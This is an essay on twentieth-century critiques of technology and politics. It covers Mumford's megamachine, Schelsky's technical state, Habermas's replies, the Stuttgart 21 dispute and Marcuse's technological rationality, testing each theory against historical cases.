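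Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Neolithic. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may include machines, but the farmer or craftsman who uses them also directs them. Authoritarian technics is large and centrally controlled. Mumford called it "immensely powerful, but inherently unstable", and thought democratic technics weaker but more durable. A fault at the centre can stop a whole network, but village mills work independently, so the others keep running if a storm wrecks one.

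However, the scale of a technology is a poor guide to who controls it. Slaves worked in Athenian potteries, and at least one vase painter signed his work as a slave, although Mumford wrote that no slave-driver's whip had left its mark on the city's fifth-century pottery. Large works can be under local control. Dutch landowners have elected boards to manage their dikes and drainage since the Middle Ages.

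### The first megamachine

Mumford traced authoritarian technics back to the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that does work under human control. In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford argued that the labour army that built the pyramids fits this definition, although its parts were people.

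The king gave the orders. Priests supplied the astronomy and the calendar, and kept their knowledge secret so that nobody could expose their mistakes. A bureaucracy of scribes and overseers passed the orders down unaltered and collected the taxes that fed everyone. Skilled craftsmen did the fine work, and labourers drafted from the farms hauled the stone. They had no wheels or pulleys, yet the sides of the Great Pyramid, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches.

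Mumford put the Great Pyramid's workforce at 100,000 men, or about 10,000 horsepower (roughly 7.5 megawatts). The headcount comes from Herodotus, who visited Egypt some two thousand years after the pyramid was built. Archaeologists who have excavated the builders' settlement at Giza usually estimate 20,000 to 30,000. They also found bakeries and the bones of many cattle, sheep and goats, so the state seems to have fed its workers well, and force was probably not the only thing that kept them at work.

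Mumford also thought the human machine was fragile, because it "went dead" when the king lost his authority. He wrote that a shattering revolt came soon after the Great Pyramid was built. In fact, the Old Kingdom lasted nearly four more centuries, though its later pyramids were much smaller.

### What the modern one adds

In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) found the same parts in the American project to build the atomic bomb.

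| Part | Pyramid age | Modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Divine king | Wartime president |
| Secret knowledge | Priests | Scientists working in secret |
| Passing on orders | Scribes and overseers | Government departments, electronic communications |
| Labour | Drafted peasants | Industry and automatic machines |
| Main source of obedience | Punishment and belief in the king | Rewards and belief in the machine |

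Automatic machines removed what Mumford considered the old system's worst weakness, its dependence on people who might disobey. Computers could also watch the people who remained. In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, the historian of technology Zachary Loeb quotes Mumford's fear that "no action, no conversation" would eventually escape them. Mumford accepted the use of computers as long as people kept the right to make the final decision. He later influenced Joseph Weizenbaum's writing on computers.

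The "pentagon" in Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power* is a set of five things that people can exchange for one another: power, property, productivity, profit and publicity. In the seventh chapter, Mumford argued that earlier megamachines had stagnated because they lived on tribute and plunder. The modern megamachine also added profit, which gave people a reason to keep expanding production. They had no natural point at which to stop, because too much money doesn't make people ill the way too much food does.

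Mumford thought that even the managers and scientists were trapped, because authority now lay in the system itself and no visible person gave commands. This claim is hard to reconcile with the idea of a centrally commanded machine. It also doesn't fit the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy rejected the air strike his military chiefs recommended and chose a naval blockade.

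### Does the comparison with Egypt hold?

Mumford's comparison of ancient Egypt with the United States only gives a new name to something historians already knew if it means that both organized large numbers of people in a hierarchy. The stronger claim, that the two were essentially the same machine, needs more support than the fact that both built enormous things. Mumford called rocket-building the modern equivalent of pyramid-building, but by 1970 rockets had launched satellites that carried telephone calls and photographed the weather, while the pyramids gave Egyptian farmers no comparable benefit.

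The literary historian Leo Marx asked how the idea of the megamachine could have passed from the ancient Egyptians to modern engineers. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, suggests that it could have survived in humanity's collective unconscious, as the psychologist Carl Jung thought some images did, but that suggestion itself needs explaining. Mumford's own, more ordinary explanation is that Benedictine monasteries kept strict hours and careful accounts, merchants and tax offices adopted their methods, and factory owners later combined these with military discipline. Historians can check this account, but it covers only the period from the sixth century AD, long after the pharaohs.

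### War and the threat of war

Mumford thought the armed minority who invented organized warfare had also assembled the first megamachine, by forcing farming villages to obey and pay tribute. He called war the megamachine's "body and soul", and thought keeping the threat of war alive was the surest way to hold its parts together. He described the Cold War as an essential device for expanding the megamachine.

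Mumford argues that a military organization needs an enemy in order to keep growing, which reverses the usual view that a government arms because it has an enemy. Understanding this would let citizens disarm safely if the enemy were mostly a pretext, but it would not protect them from a real enemy if they disarmed unilaterally.

The bomb project partly supports Mumford. The United States began it because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. However, the United States was still at war with Japan, so the end of the Cold War is a better test. American military spending fell from about 6% of national output in 1986 to about 3% in 2000, so the Soviet threat had been more than a pretext. But the United States still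 spent far more than any other country after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Mumford also exaggerated the growth of the military economy. He wrote that the $35 billion spent on atomic energy in twenty years was more than all American military spending in the Second World War, which was in fact about $300 billion.

### The magnificent bribe

Mumford argued that people consented to modern authoritarian technics because it had adopted one democratic principle, that everyone should have a share of the goods. He called this offer "a magnificent bribe". People may claim food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that only a few could once enjoy. In return, they must ask only for what the system provides and accept all of it, in amounts that suit the system rather than themselves. Once they agree, he wrote, "no further choice remains".

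Henry Ford secured his workers' consent to the assembly line with higher pay. After he introduced the moving line in 1913, so many people left that turnover reached 370% that year. In January 1914 he roughly doubled the pay, to five dollars a day. Turnover fell to 54% that year and 16% the next. To qualify for the full amount, workers had to satisfy company investigators that they lived soberly. They gave up control over the pace of their work and some privacy for a wage that could buy a Model T in about four months.

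The first two parts of Mumford's argument fit this case well, but the third does not, because Ford's workers could still demand something else despite their high pay. Ford gave up the home inspections in the early 1920s, and in 1941 his workers went on strike and made him recognize their union.

Mumford expected choice to disappear because he thought that people who relied on machines for everything would lose confidence in their own abilities, and that the small workshops and farms they might have gone back to would close. In *The Cult of Anti-Life*, Mumford (1970) also observed that repairs hid the damage of two world wars, because people had rebuilt their bombed cities so quickly that even eyewitnesses had almost forgotten the destruction.

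But people do not accept everything on offer. Ford lost about $250 million on the Edsel, a heavily advertised car that it launched in 1957 and dropped two years later, though Ellul would have pointed out that the customers who refused an Edsel mostly bought another car. Childbirth, one of Mumford's own examples, is a better case. Nearly all American women gave birth in hospital by 1970, and nearly all still do, but parents have since got hospitals to give up heavy routine sedation and let fathers into the delivery room.

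The bribe Mumford describes also explains consent only among people who have received it, and in 1970 most of the world's people had neither a car nor a telephone. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books wanted to separate what sounded plausible in Lexington, Massachusetts, or Palo Alto from what ought to sound true everywhere.

### An arbitrary taboo

Mumford used "technological imperative" to mean two duties, to keep inventing things and to accept whatever anyone invents. His usage extends the slogan that what can be made must be made, and is largely unrelated to Winner's or Woodward's. Dissident Voice's *Prophet of Techno-Servitude* quotes his complaint that people surrendered to novelties "unconditionally just because they are offered". Mumford considered the imperative as arbitrary as any primitive taboo. On this view, people obey it because they believe they must, but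 are able to stop.

The rulers of Hawaii abolished an actual system of taboos in 1819. One of its rules forbade men and women to eat together, on pain of death. The new king, Kamehameha II, ate with the women at a public feast and then ordered the temples destroyed. Defenders of the old religion rebelled and lost a battle that December. Rules that had governed daily life for centuries lost their force within weeks, but ending them required royal authority and military force.

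Mumford described his 1964 essay as a warning, not a prediction, and in 1970 he wrote that a society run by computers was possible but "not determined". Some readers have called him a technological determinist because of sentences such as "no further choice remains". Swer calls him a voluntarist, because Mumford thought that human wishes and beliefs produced technology and could change it. Francis (2009), in *The Technological Imperative in Canada*, also reads him as treating technology as a human creation that exists for human ends.

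### Can people sort good techniques from bad?

Mumford wanted to keep some technologies and cut others back. Ellul had already rejected this kind of selection in *The Technological Society*, ten years before Mumford's essay. He argued that techniques form a single whole, and that people misunderstand them if they try to keep some and discard others, or to separate a technique from its use. He disagreed that a driver can use a car either to travel or to kill his neighbours, because he considered killing them a crime and not a use of the car. On this view, the car's use is ordinary driving, so people who object to what ordinary driving does to a city cannot blame misuse.

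He also argued that scientists had to develop the atomic bomb before they could develop nuclear power. Canada is a partial exception. It took part in the wartime research and went on to build power stations but no bomb of its own. But it could not keep civilian and military uses separate in India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

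Mumford and Ellul disagreed partly because Ellul objected to people judging everything by efficiency, while Mumford objected to central command. Mumford wanted to redesign cities for walkers, for example. Planners would have to count pedestrians and time their journeys, which Ellul would regard as one more technique. Mumford could agree without objecting, provided the residents were in charge. Conversely, he thought the Great Pyramid was wonderfully precise but "the most sterile possible use of man power", so efficiency can't have been what made it authoritarian.

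Mumford is more convincing about cars, because a town can close its centre to private cars and still let ambulances in. Ellul's point is stronger for techniques that share materials and skills, as nuclear reactors and bombs do.

### Is a change of belief enough?

The Society for the History of Technology's *Lewis Mumford* quotes a 1970 passage in which Mumford wrote that the next move was up to people who had stopped believing in the machine. He thought the gates of the "technocratic prison" would then open automatically, and that people could begin with "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal".

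Several critics found this naive. Swer reports that the historian Rosalind Williams accepted that the myths behind authoritarian systems might be illusions, but objected that the systems themselves are real. Robert Casillo asked where anyone could withdraw to if the megamachine was everywhere. Ellul similarly criticized the "simplistic optimism" of Charles Reich, whose *The Greening of America* (1970) predicted that a new consciousness among the young would transform society.

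In Swer's defence of Mumford, withdrawal is only the first step. Reformers who still think mechanically would rebuild the same system, so they need a different idea of how to live before they can build anything better. Swer adds that even an authoritarian system can do nothing once people stop consenting to operate it.

Hungary's history supports both sides. In October 1956 so many Hungarians stopped obeying their communist government that it collapsed within days, but Soviet tanks restored communist rule in November. In 1989 the ruling party gave up its monopoly on power, and the Soviet Union did not intervene. Withdrawing consent worked only when nobody was willing to use force against it. In line with Williams's point, Hungarians afterwards kept their Soviet-designed nuclear power station running because they still needed the electricity.

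Mumford's own campaigns relied on more than withdrawal. In the 1950s he joined the opposition to Robert Moses's plan to run a road through Washington Square Park in New York. The campaigners petitioned and lobbied officials, and the city closed the park to cars in 1958.

### From bribe to blackmail

Loeb argues that the bribe matters most while a technology is new. It wins over the first users, and their example wins over others. Later, many people come to dislike the technology but keep using it because they would otherwise lose touch with everyone else. Loeb calls this "megatechnic blackmail". His main example is Facebook, whose members may get little from it but still have a lot to lose if they leave. He cites the media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer, who described abstaining from Facebook as a privilege.

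The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this kind of loss among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. Yet they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The students seem to have wanted the apps mainly to avoid being the only ones without them.

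"Blackmail" is a slightly misleading word, since nobody has to make a threat. People who abstain lose out because of what their friends and classmates do, much as states that abstain lose out because of what their rivals do. No single company's hold is permanent, either. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to about a third in 2022. Many of them used Instagram, which has the same owner, and Loeb would say they had only moved from one part of the megamachine to another.

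If Loeb is right, Mumford's remedy is no longer enough. The students could already imagine life without the apps and on average preferred it, so they did not need anyone to free them from a taboo. They needed the others to leave at the same time. Governments can sometimes arrange this. Since 2018 France has banned pupils from using mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools, so a child without a phone misses much less during the school day.

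## How expert constraints displace political decision

In a lecture to a research association in North Rhine-Westphalia on 15 March 1961, Helmut Schelsky argued that modern states increasingly do what is technically required, which leaves politicians and voters less and less to decide. He thought governments were losing the kind of freedom the French parliament had in deciding whether to ban phones in schools.

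### A world that people have made

Schelsky started from the philosopher Arnold Gehlen's idea that human beings have few natural advantages and make tools to compensate. The political scientist Sophie Haring writes in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?* ("Rule of experts or rule of constraints?") that he thought modern technique went well beyond tools. Engineers break a thing or an action down into elements that do not occur separately in nature and recombine them in whatever way works best. Psychologists and managers do the same with people and organizations. People in industrial countries therefore live in a world they have largely made themselves.

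Schelsky argued that every technical success immediately causes social and psychological problems, which people can solve only with more techniques. For example, when doctors keep more people alive into old age, a country needs pensions, nursing homes and staff who know how to run them. Since nobody can foresee which problems the next solution will cause, governments can't plan far ahead and mostly react.

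The German word *Sachzwang*, from *Sache* (thing or matter) and *Zwang* (compulsion), means a constraint that seems to lie in the facts themselves and so leaves nothing to decide.

Much of this is close to Ellul. Schelsky's cycle of problems and solutions resembles Ellul's self-augmentation. Like Ellul, he used the English phrase "one best way" and counted methods of managing economies and people as techniques. Truth and Power's *Jacques Ellul on politics in the age of advanced technology* quotes a passage in which Ellul allows the popular will to operate only within limits that technical necessities have already set. These similarities suggest that Schelsky knew Ellul's book, which had been out in French for seven years. Haring traces other parts of the argument to Gehlen and to the American James Burnham, whose *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) predicted that managers would take over from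 owners. She also notes that Schelsky thought people submit to constraints of their own making, rather than to technology as an independent power.

Rivalry between states plays no part in this cycle, since a country with no neighbours would still have to look after its old people. The political scientist Michael Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie* ("The 'Technical State' as Ideology and Utopia"), quotes a passage in which Schelsky treats relations between states as one of the things that scientific civilization changes, not as a cause of the change. A treaty that reduced competition between states would therefore leave Schelsky's constraints in place.

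### The technical state

In Schelsky's model of the "technical state", the state is the body that meets these requirements. Officials have to operate a running apparatus properly, and nobody rules in the old sense of one person commanding another. The statesman analyses problems, designs solutions and carries them out. As science improves, he has fewer options to choose from, until experts can identify the one best solution and nothing is left to vote on.

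Elections and parliaments survive in this model but decide much less. The government administers what is necessary, parliament checks that it does so competently, and the people become an "object of state techniques". Politicians mainly persuade the public to accept measures that experts have already worked out. Schelsky wrote that the technical state takes away democracy's substance "without being anti-democratic". It needs no revolution or new constitution, because the old institutions can remain as empty shells. *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), a conference paper, found no direct indication in his theory of what new forms of social control such a state would use.

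Schelsky accepted that West Germany had not reached this point. Experts still contradicted one another, and politicians could choose between their reports. He expected the disagreements to shrink as knowledge grew. This is the weakest step in the argument, because experts often disagree about goals as well as facts, and more knowledge would not settle a choice between a faster plant and a safer one.

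Schelsky presented all this as a description, and it is unclear whether he welcomed it. Haring reads the model as a dystopia, but notes that he criticized interest groups for obstructing the common good, which he thought the experts' proposals served better. That criticism is hard to reconcile with neutrality. When he later helped to plan the new university at Bielefeld, he obtained a freedom from interference that no later planner was given. He seems to have found the technical state bleak for the individual but an acceptable way to get things done.

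### The German technocracy debate

Schelsky belonged to a group of conservatives that included Gehlen, the sociologist Hans Freyer and the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff. The historian of ideas Jens Hacke (2011), in *Stuttgart 21*, describes them as former enemies of the Weimar Republic who had become involved with Nazism and still distrusted liberal democracy after the war. They relied on technology to hold society together, whereas older conservatives had relied on religion, tradition and rank. Forsthoff (1971), in *Der Staat der Industriegesellschaft* ("The State of Industrial Society"), called West Germany the model case of such a state because the conditions of its founding had exposed it more than most countries to the effects of industrial society.

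Younger social scientists on the left, among them Claus Offe and Dieter Senghaas, attacked the theory in the 1960s. According to Greven, the dispute soon turned to whether West Germans could make their society more democratic. Another critic, Martin Greiffenhagen, objected that people recognize a decision as purely factual only if they already share values, which citizens of modern societies rarely do. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who was no radical, agreed that governments depended on experts. But he insisted that experts only prepare the options and must still win the consent of citizens, who judge by common sense.

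The participants often used "technocracy" to mean different things, and by 1973 the philosopher Hans Lenk could list twelve interpretations. Haring reduces the confusion by separating rule by experts from rule by constraints. The French writer Henri de Saint-Simon and the economist Thorstein Veblen wanted qualified people to govern, and Veblen proposed a "soviet of technicians" to run American industry. In Schelsky's model, constraints govern, and experts have no more choice than anyone else. This makes his theory harder to oppose, since protesting against a fact is pointless, whereas citizens can remove a council of engineers.

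### Work and interaction

Jürgen Habermas (1968), a philosopher and sociologist in Frankfurt, gave the best-known reply in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'?"), which he wrote partly as a criticism of Marcuse. He accepted that Western politics had come to look rather as Schelsky described it, but denied that technology itself had caused this.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of action. "Work" means controlling things by technical rules and choosing the best strategy for a given aim. "Interaction" is what people do together under norms that at least two of them understand and accept. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge breaks a technical rule, and the bridge may fall regardless of what anyone thinks. A driver who crosses without paying the toll breaks a norm, and other people have to impose the fine.

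| | Work | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Technical rules and strategies | Social norms |
| What makes a rule valid | It rests on true statements or correct reasoning | The people concerned recognize it |
| What follows a breach | Failure | Punishment |
| What counts as progress | More control over things | Freer discussion and less domination |

Habermas distinguished work from interaction to explain why technical knowledge cannot replace political agreement. The distinction is analytical, since most activities involve both. For example, engineers' tests of how much weight a bridge will carry cannot determine who ought to pay for it.

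### Technocratic consciousness

Habermas thought people had come to overlook this difference for historical reasons. In his account, nineteenth-century capitalism justified inequality by the claim that people exchanged goods and labour fairly in the market. That claim lost credibility from the last quarter of the century, as governments intervened more and more to prevent economic crises. In its place, governments offered minimum welfare, secure jobs and stable incomes, which required steady growth. Politics became largely a matter of preventing breakdowns, which experts can do without public debate. Debate might even get in their way, since people could start to question the arrangements the experts were trying to keep stable.

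In a democracy, however, the public must be willing to be left out of decisions. Habermas argued that belief in science and technology made people willing. In his view, social interests still determined the direction and speed of technical progress. But because growth did depend on that progress, people could easily think that it dictated policy too. If they believe this, they will accept that an election is only a choice between rival teams of managers.

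He called this belief "technocratic consciousness". It presents choices among interests as technical problems and so removes them from public discussion. Suppose a finance minister asks economists which tax cut would raise output most, and announces their answer as the only responsible policy. Even if the economists are right about output, the minister has already decided that output matters more than who gets the money, and people who argue only about the forecast will never discuss that choice.

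Habermas therefore disagreed with Schelsky's view that political decisions were disappearing. He thought people were still making them but had stopped recognizing them as political. He wrote that nobody had put the technocratic programme into practice anywhere, even in outline, though he thought large organizations were moving towards it.

"The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", another of Habermas's essays from the 1960s, describes three ways experts and politicians can work together. In the decisionistic model, which he associated with the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the aims and experts supply the means. In the technocratic model, which is Schelsky's, the experts' findings determine the decision and the politician only fills gaps in their knowledge. Habermas preferred a pragmatistic model, taken from the American philosopher John Dewey. Experts tell politicians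 what is possible, politicians tell experts what people need, and both revise their views in front of a public that can join the discussion. For example, an aim may turn out to be unaffordable, or a new technique may suggest an aim that nobody had considered. Habermas admitted that this model requires an interested public, which he thought West Germany largely lacked.

### The Stuttgart railway station

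German politicians defended so many policies as *alternativlos* ("without alternative") in 2010 that a jury of linguists named the term the worst word of the year. Hacke tests the theory of the technical state against one of that year's largest disputes, over the Stuttgart 21 railway project. The plan was to replace Stuttgart's terminus with an underground station that trains could run straight through.

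At first the project seemed to confirm Schelsky's view. The state parliament approved it by 115 votes to 15 in October 2006, with only the Greens against. Hacke reports that the planners had excluded critical experts from the start and refused to admit alternative plans. The federal government, the state, the city, the railway company and the European Union were all involved, so it was unclear who was responsible. He thought that even the people who had planned and approved the project came to believe they were carrying out an anonymous *Sachzwang*.

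But the opponents had an alternative, which was to modernize the old terminus. If the facts had allowed only one solution, the planners could have let the critics present their schemes and watched them fail. Their decision to shut the critics out suggests they were protecting a choice, which fits Habermas much better than Schelsky. Hacke also observes that planning takes so long that a design is up to date for only a few years. Even the best scheme available when parliament approved it may not be the best by the time it opens.

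Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the project in 2010. Schelsky's model does not allow for such a protest, which in a technical state would have no good reason and no chance of success. The protest also conflicts with Habermas's expectation of a largely passive public, although Hacke partly supports him by noting that most citizens had taken no interest in the plans for years.

The state government then appointed a mediator, the retired politician Heiner Geißler, who had engineers from both sides argue on live television. The railway company agreed to simulate whether the new station could handle 49 trains in the busiest hour, about 30% more than the old one did. A simulation can answer that technical question, but it could not establish whether the money would do more good on other lines, or how much the old trees in the park beside the station were worth.

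Geißler's hearings came fairly close to Habermas's third model, but they took place after the partners had signed the contracts and started building. In a state referendum in November 2011, 58.9% of voters wanted the state to keep funding the project. They had heard the alternatives and still chose the plan that officials had presented as unavoidable. So officials can falsely claim that a plan has no alternative even when most people would choose that plan anyway.

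The referendum was not quite a fresh choice, though, because withdrawing had a cost, which the railway company put at about €1.5 billion and opponents put much lower. Voters were also given an official budget of about €4.5 billion, and the estimate has since passed €11 billion.

### Greven's assessment

Greven held in 1987 that the theory of the technical state is false as a description, works as an ideology for people in power, and expresses an old utopian wish for a society without rulers.

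Greven's main argument was that every society has to decide which values will bind its members and how to distribute scarce goods. Technology has ended neither scarcity nor disagreement about values, so people still have to make these decisions. He added that even engineers rarely have one best way to solve a problem, and that what looks like the best technical solution is often just the most profitable one under existing conditions. He denied that any technical law would determine whether the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, then finished but not yet running, would open. The government abandoned the reactor in 1991.

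Greven also thought that so many people believed the theory because they were generalizing from their experience of politics, not of technology. Small groups of professionals bargain in private, and everyone else sees only the result, which looks unalterable. Anyone who joins the bargaining finds people with power and opposing interests. This explanation fits Stuttgart well, since the plan there looked like a necessity until the argument was televised.

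Greven then made the same charge against the left. Radical critics of technology argued that nuclear power was a new category of problem, which ordinary politics could not legitimately decide because the risks were incalculable or irreversible. Greven agreed that the dangers might be very great, but he argued that somebody still had to decide what to do about them, and that calling the answer self-evident was another way of avoiding the argument.

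Greven also included Habermas and Marcuse among the believers in the technical state. This is only partly fair to Habermas. Greven had in mind *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), in which Habermas left the economy and the administration to run largely by their own logic. But in 1968 Habermas had rejected the idea that technical progress determines policy.

### When the constraint is real

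Greven listed ten political disputes of the day, including abortion law and membership of NATO, and said there was no right or wrong answer to any of them, only results that benefit some people more than others. This goes too far, because some policies are impossible, and a government that says so is not necessarily hiding anything.

Pensions are a good example. Suppose workers' contributions fund current retirees' pensions. The contribution rate then has to equal the pension, as a share of the average wage, divided by the number of workers per pensioner. With three workers per pensioner, a pension worth 48% of the average wage requires a contribution of 16%. If the population ages until there are 30 million workers and 15 million pensioners, a 16% contribution no longer covers that pension, and the government has three simple ways to respond.

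| Response | Contribution rate | Pension | Workers per pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise contributions | 24% | 48% | 2 |
| Cut pensions | 16% | 32% | 2 |
| Have 3.75 million people work instead of drawing a pension | 16% | 48% | 3 |

When the population ages, a government cannot keep contributions, pensions and the retirement age all as they were unless money comes from somewhere else, such as taxes. No vote can change that. But the government can still choose whether workers, pensioners or people near retirement will bear the cost, so a minister who says that ageing leaves no alternative to cutting pensions is wrong.

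A defender of Schelsky could answer that governments sometimes have no such choice left. On 16 September 1992 the British government tried to keep the pound above its minimum value in the European exchange rate mechanism. It spent billions from its reserves and announced that interest rates would rise from 10% to 15% in a single day. Traders kept selling pounds, and Britain left the mechanism that evening. Ministers had wanted to stay and had used every means they were willing to use, so the constraint was more than a pretext.

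But the government had chosen to join the mechanism two years earlier, and its ministers had insisted for months that there was no acceptable alternative to staying in. Within a week of leaving, it cut interest rates to 9%.

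## How technical reason becomes political domination

Herbert Marcuse agreed with Schelsky that people in industrial countries increasingly treat technical requirements as beyond argument, but he thought these requirements served some people at the expense of others. He called the reasoning behind this attitude, in which only efficient control counts as reasonable, "technological rationality". During more than twenty years of work on the idea, he changed his mind about whether machines are neutral.

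### The motorist and the map

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, began with the idea of reason held by defenders of individual freedom in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They believed that people could work out for themselves how to live, and should reject any custom that their own reasoning did not support. Marcuse thought this idea suited a society of small independent producers, whose success depended largely on their own decisions. Mechanization then favoured large firms. He quoted a remark that an advantage gained by one competitor becomes a necessity to the rest, "on pain of defeat". Most people ended up working for such firms, where they succeeded by finding the best means to goals that somebody else had set.

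Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a highway map, on which towns, lakes and mountains are obstacles to get round. Signs tell him where to turn and even where to admire the view, and advertisements tell him when to stop for a drink. Marcuse accepted that all this was for the driver's comfort and safety, and that others had done his thinking, "perhaps for the better". Anyone who insisted on finding his own way would seem a crank.

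The example works because nobody forces the driver to do anything. Business also gains from his journey. American oil companies gave away millions of road maps in those years and profited from every mile the maps encouraged people to drive. But people who follow road maps can still object to the roads. In 1959, after residents protested, San Francisco's supervisors rejected seven of the ten freeways planned for the city.

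Marcuse found the same attitude in factories. Frederick Taylor had promised that scientific management would replace force and opinion with fact and law, so that a code of laws would settle every worker's complaint. Workers can reasonably accuse a foreman of unfairness, but they look foolish complaining about a measurement. Yet the measurement also depends on judgment, because the engineer with the stopwatch must decide how much rest to allow before setting a fair day's work.

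Organized opponents picked up these habits too. Unions and workers' parties built large bureaucracies of their own to bargain with giant firms, and Marcuse thought they came to want a larger share of the existing order more than they wanted a new order.

### Comfort

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) added a reason why people might not even wish to object. Like Mumford with his "magnificent bribe", he thought a rising standard of living secured people's consent, but he also thought it changed what they wanted. He called a need "false" if particular interests had imposed it on people and it perpetuated toil, aggressiveness, misery or injustice. He counted most wishes to relax, have fun and buy advertised goods as false needs.

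It is hard to say who should decide which needs are false. Marcuse rejected any tribunal and said that people must answer for themselves, but only once they are free enough for the answer to be their own. If a welder who is not yet free says she really wants a new car, her answer doesn't count. She can become free only by recognizing which of her needs are false, and she can't reliably do that until she is free. Marcuse recognized this circularity but did not resolve it.

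Marcuse found better evidence in industry. At the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès, in south-western France, a job brought sickness benefits and a pension. The sociologist Serge Mallet, whom Marcuse quotes, found workers' delegates checking the company's accounts as carefully as shareholders would, and unions postponing wage claims when the firm needed money to invest. Marcuse read this as a sign that the workers had joined the system. But the delegates also began to dispute the company's costs and criticize its bad deals, which worried the directors.

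Comfort did not always keep workers quiet. In 1972 workers at the General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, who were among the better-paid factory workers in the country, struck for three weeks, largely over the pace of a line that could turn out about 100 cars an hour. Marcuse could answer that they wanted a slower line, not a different society. That is true of most of them, but if only a demand for a different society counts as opposition, then opposition has always been rare in both rich and poor countries.

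Marcuse was less certain than his reputation suggests. In his introduction, he warns that the book will waver between two hypotheses: that advanced industrial society can contain any fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces exist which could break that society open.

### The permanent enemy

Fear of a foreign enemy also helped hold society together. Marcuse described the United States of the early 1960s as both a welfare state and a warfare state. Arms contracts kept factories busy, so unions joined companies in lobbying Congress for missile orders. The two main parties agreed on foreign policy and, increasingly, on everything else. Anyone who questioned the arms race threatened other people's jobs as well as their safety, and preparing for war came to seem like common sense.

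Marcuse wrote "Enemy" with a capital letter and called it permanent, because it threatened in peace as much as in war. He thought that Soviet leaders used capitalism as an enemy in the same way, and that both governments really opposed a life without domination. He claimed that the threat led people to accept the use of prosperity to prevent change, not that prosperity depended on the enemy.

Marcuse also saw how rivalry with the Soviet Union might upset this system of domination. American unions resisted automation that would cost their members jobs. A Soviet government with total control of its economy could automate faster, and Western firms would then have to follow. Ellul had argued that competition binds states to technique permanently. Marcuse thought it might lead them out of capitalism, because he believed that full automation was incompatible with an economy that runs on hired labour.

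The Soviet threat did not always prevent social change. In 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination helped communist propaganda. If the threat had been holding back a demand for a different society, that demand should have grown after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but in most Western countries the parties that opposed capitalism shrank. Comfort alone may have been enough to hold back the demand, or the demand may never have been very large.

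### Domination in the design

In 1941 Marcuse thought that technics by itself could promote freedom as easily as oppression. Nazi Germany was using efficient methods to terrorize people, but the same methods could free them from scarcity and long working hours. He even warned that enemies of machinery helped dictators. By 1964 he no longer believed that technics was neutral.

Marcuse gave his reasons most clearly in an essay on Max Weber, which he presented to German sociologists that year and published in English in *Negations* (Marcuse, 1968). Weber had called an economy "formally rational" to the extent that people can, and do, calculate in numbers how to provide for their needs. Marcuse observed that, by this definition, a fully planned economy should be more rational than a capitalist one, which leaves a good deal to the market. Yet Weber held that modern industry needed private owners.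 He argued that workers in a large plant cannot each own their tools, as a weaver might own a loom, so someone has to direct the whole.

Marcuse accepted that workers had to be separate from their tools but denied that they had to be subordinate to an owner. In his view, Weber had built a fact about capitalism into his definition of reason and then concluded that reason required capitalism. The criticism is strong but a little hard on Weber, who had written that exact capital accounting depends on the employer's domination of the workers and had called this irrational from the standpoint of human needs.

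Marcuse went much further, arguing that "not only the application of technology but technology itself is domination". He meant that the purposes of powerful people shape how machines are designed as well as how they are used, because those purposes already influence engineers' decisions about what a machine will do and who will operate it. *One-Dimensional Man* describes a society's technology as one project among several that were once possible. Dominant interests determine the initial choice, and the alternatives disappear once people have built their main institutions around that choice.

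For Marcuse, the loss of choice is political because somebody benefits from it. For Ellul, the person who compares two methods merely reads off a result, so replacing that person changes nothing. If Marcuse is right, it makes sense to ask who gains from a design and to take the decision away from them. He also wrote that the system absorbs its own administrators, who depend on the machinery as much as everyone else does. Marcuse's two claims are compatible, since a landlord can profit from a housing shortage he didn't plan and couldn't end.

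Marcuse then extended the argument to science. Since Galileo, physicists have described nature as measurable quantities with no purposes of their own. Marcuse thought that this treats nature as material to control, even before anyone has an application in mind. He thought employers came to treat workers similarly, as hours of labour. He wrote that in a peaceful world scientists would form different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". He denied wanting to revive an older physics, and accepted that modern science was far more valid than anything before it.

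The link between physics and the control of people is loose. Roman landowners treated slaves as tools without any mathematical physics, and doctors use physics to find tumours.

### Habermas's objection to a new science

Habermas answered Marcuse in the 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", which he dedicated to him for his seventieth birthday. He took his main argument from Gehlen. People have to work to stay alive, and they have gradually handed over their bodies' part in that work to tools. Hammers and wheels take over from hands and legs, engines from muscles, instruments from eyes and ears, and computers from part of the brain. Anyone with a human body and human needs has a reason to want such tools. Habermas concluded that controlling nature is part of human work in general, not specific to one class or period, and that no alternative science or technology is available.

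Marcuse had hoped that people might one day treat nature as a partner. Habermas replied that this would be a different kind of relationship, closer to interaction than to work, and couldn't replace the knowledge that work requires. People may decide to spare a forest for its own sake, but felling a tree safely requires the same mechanics whoever owns the wood.

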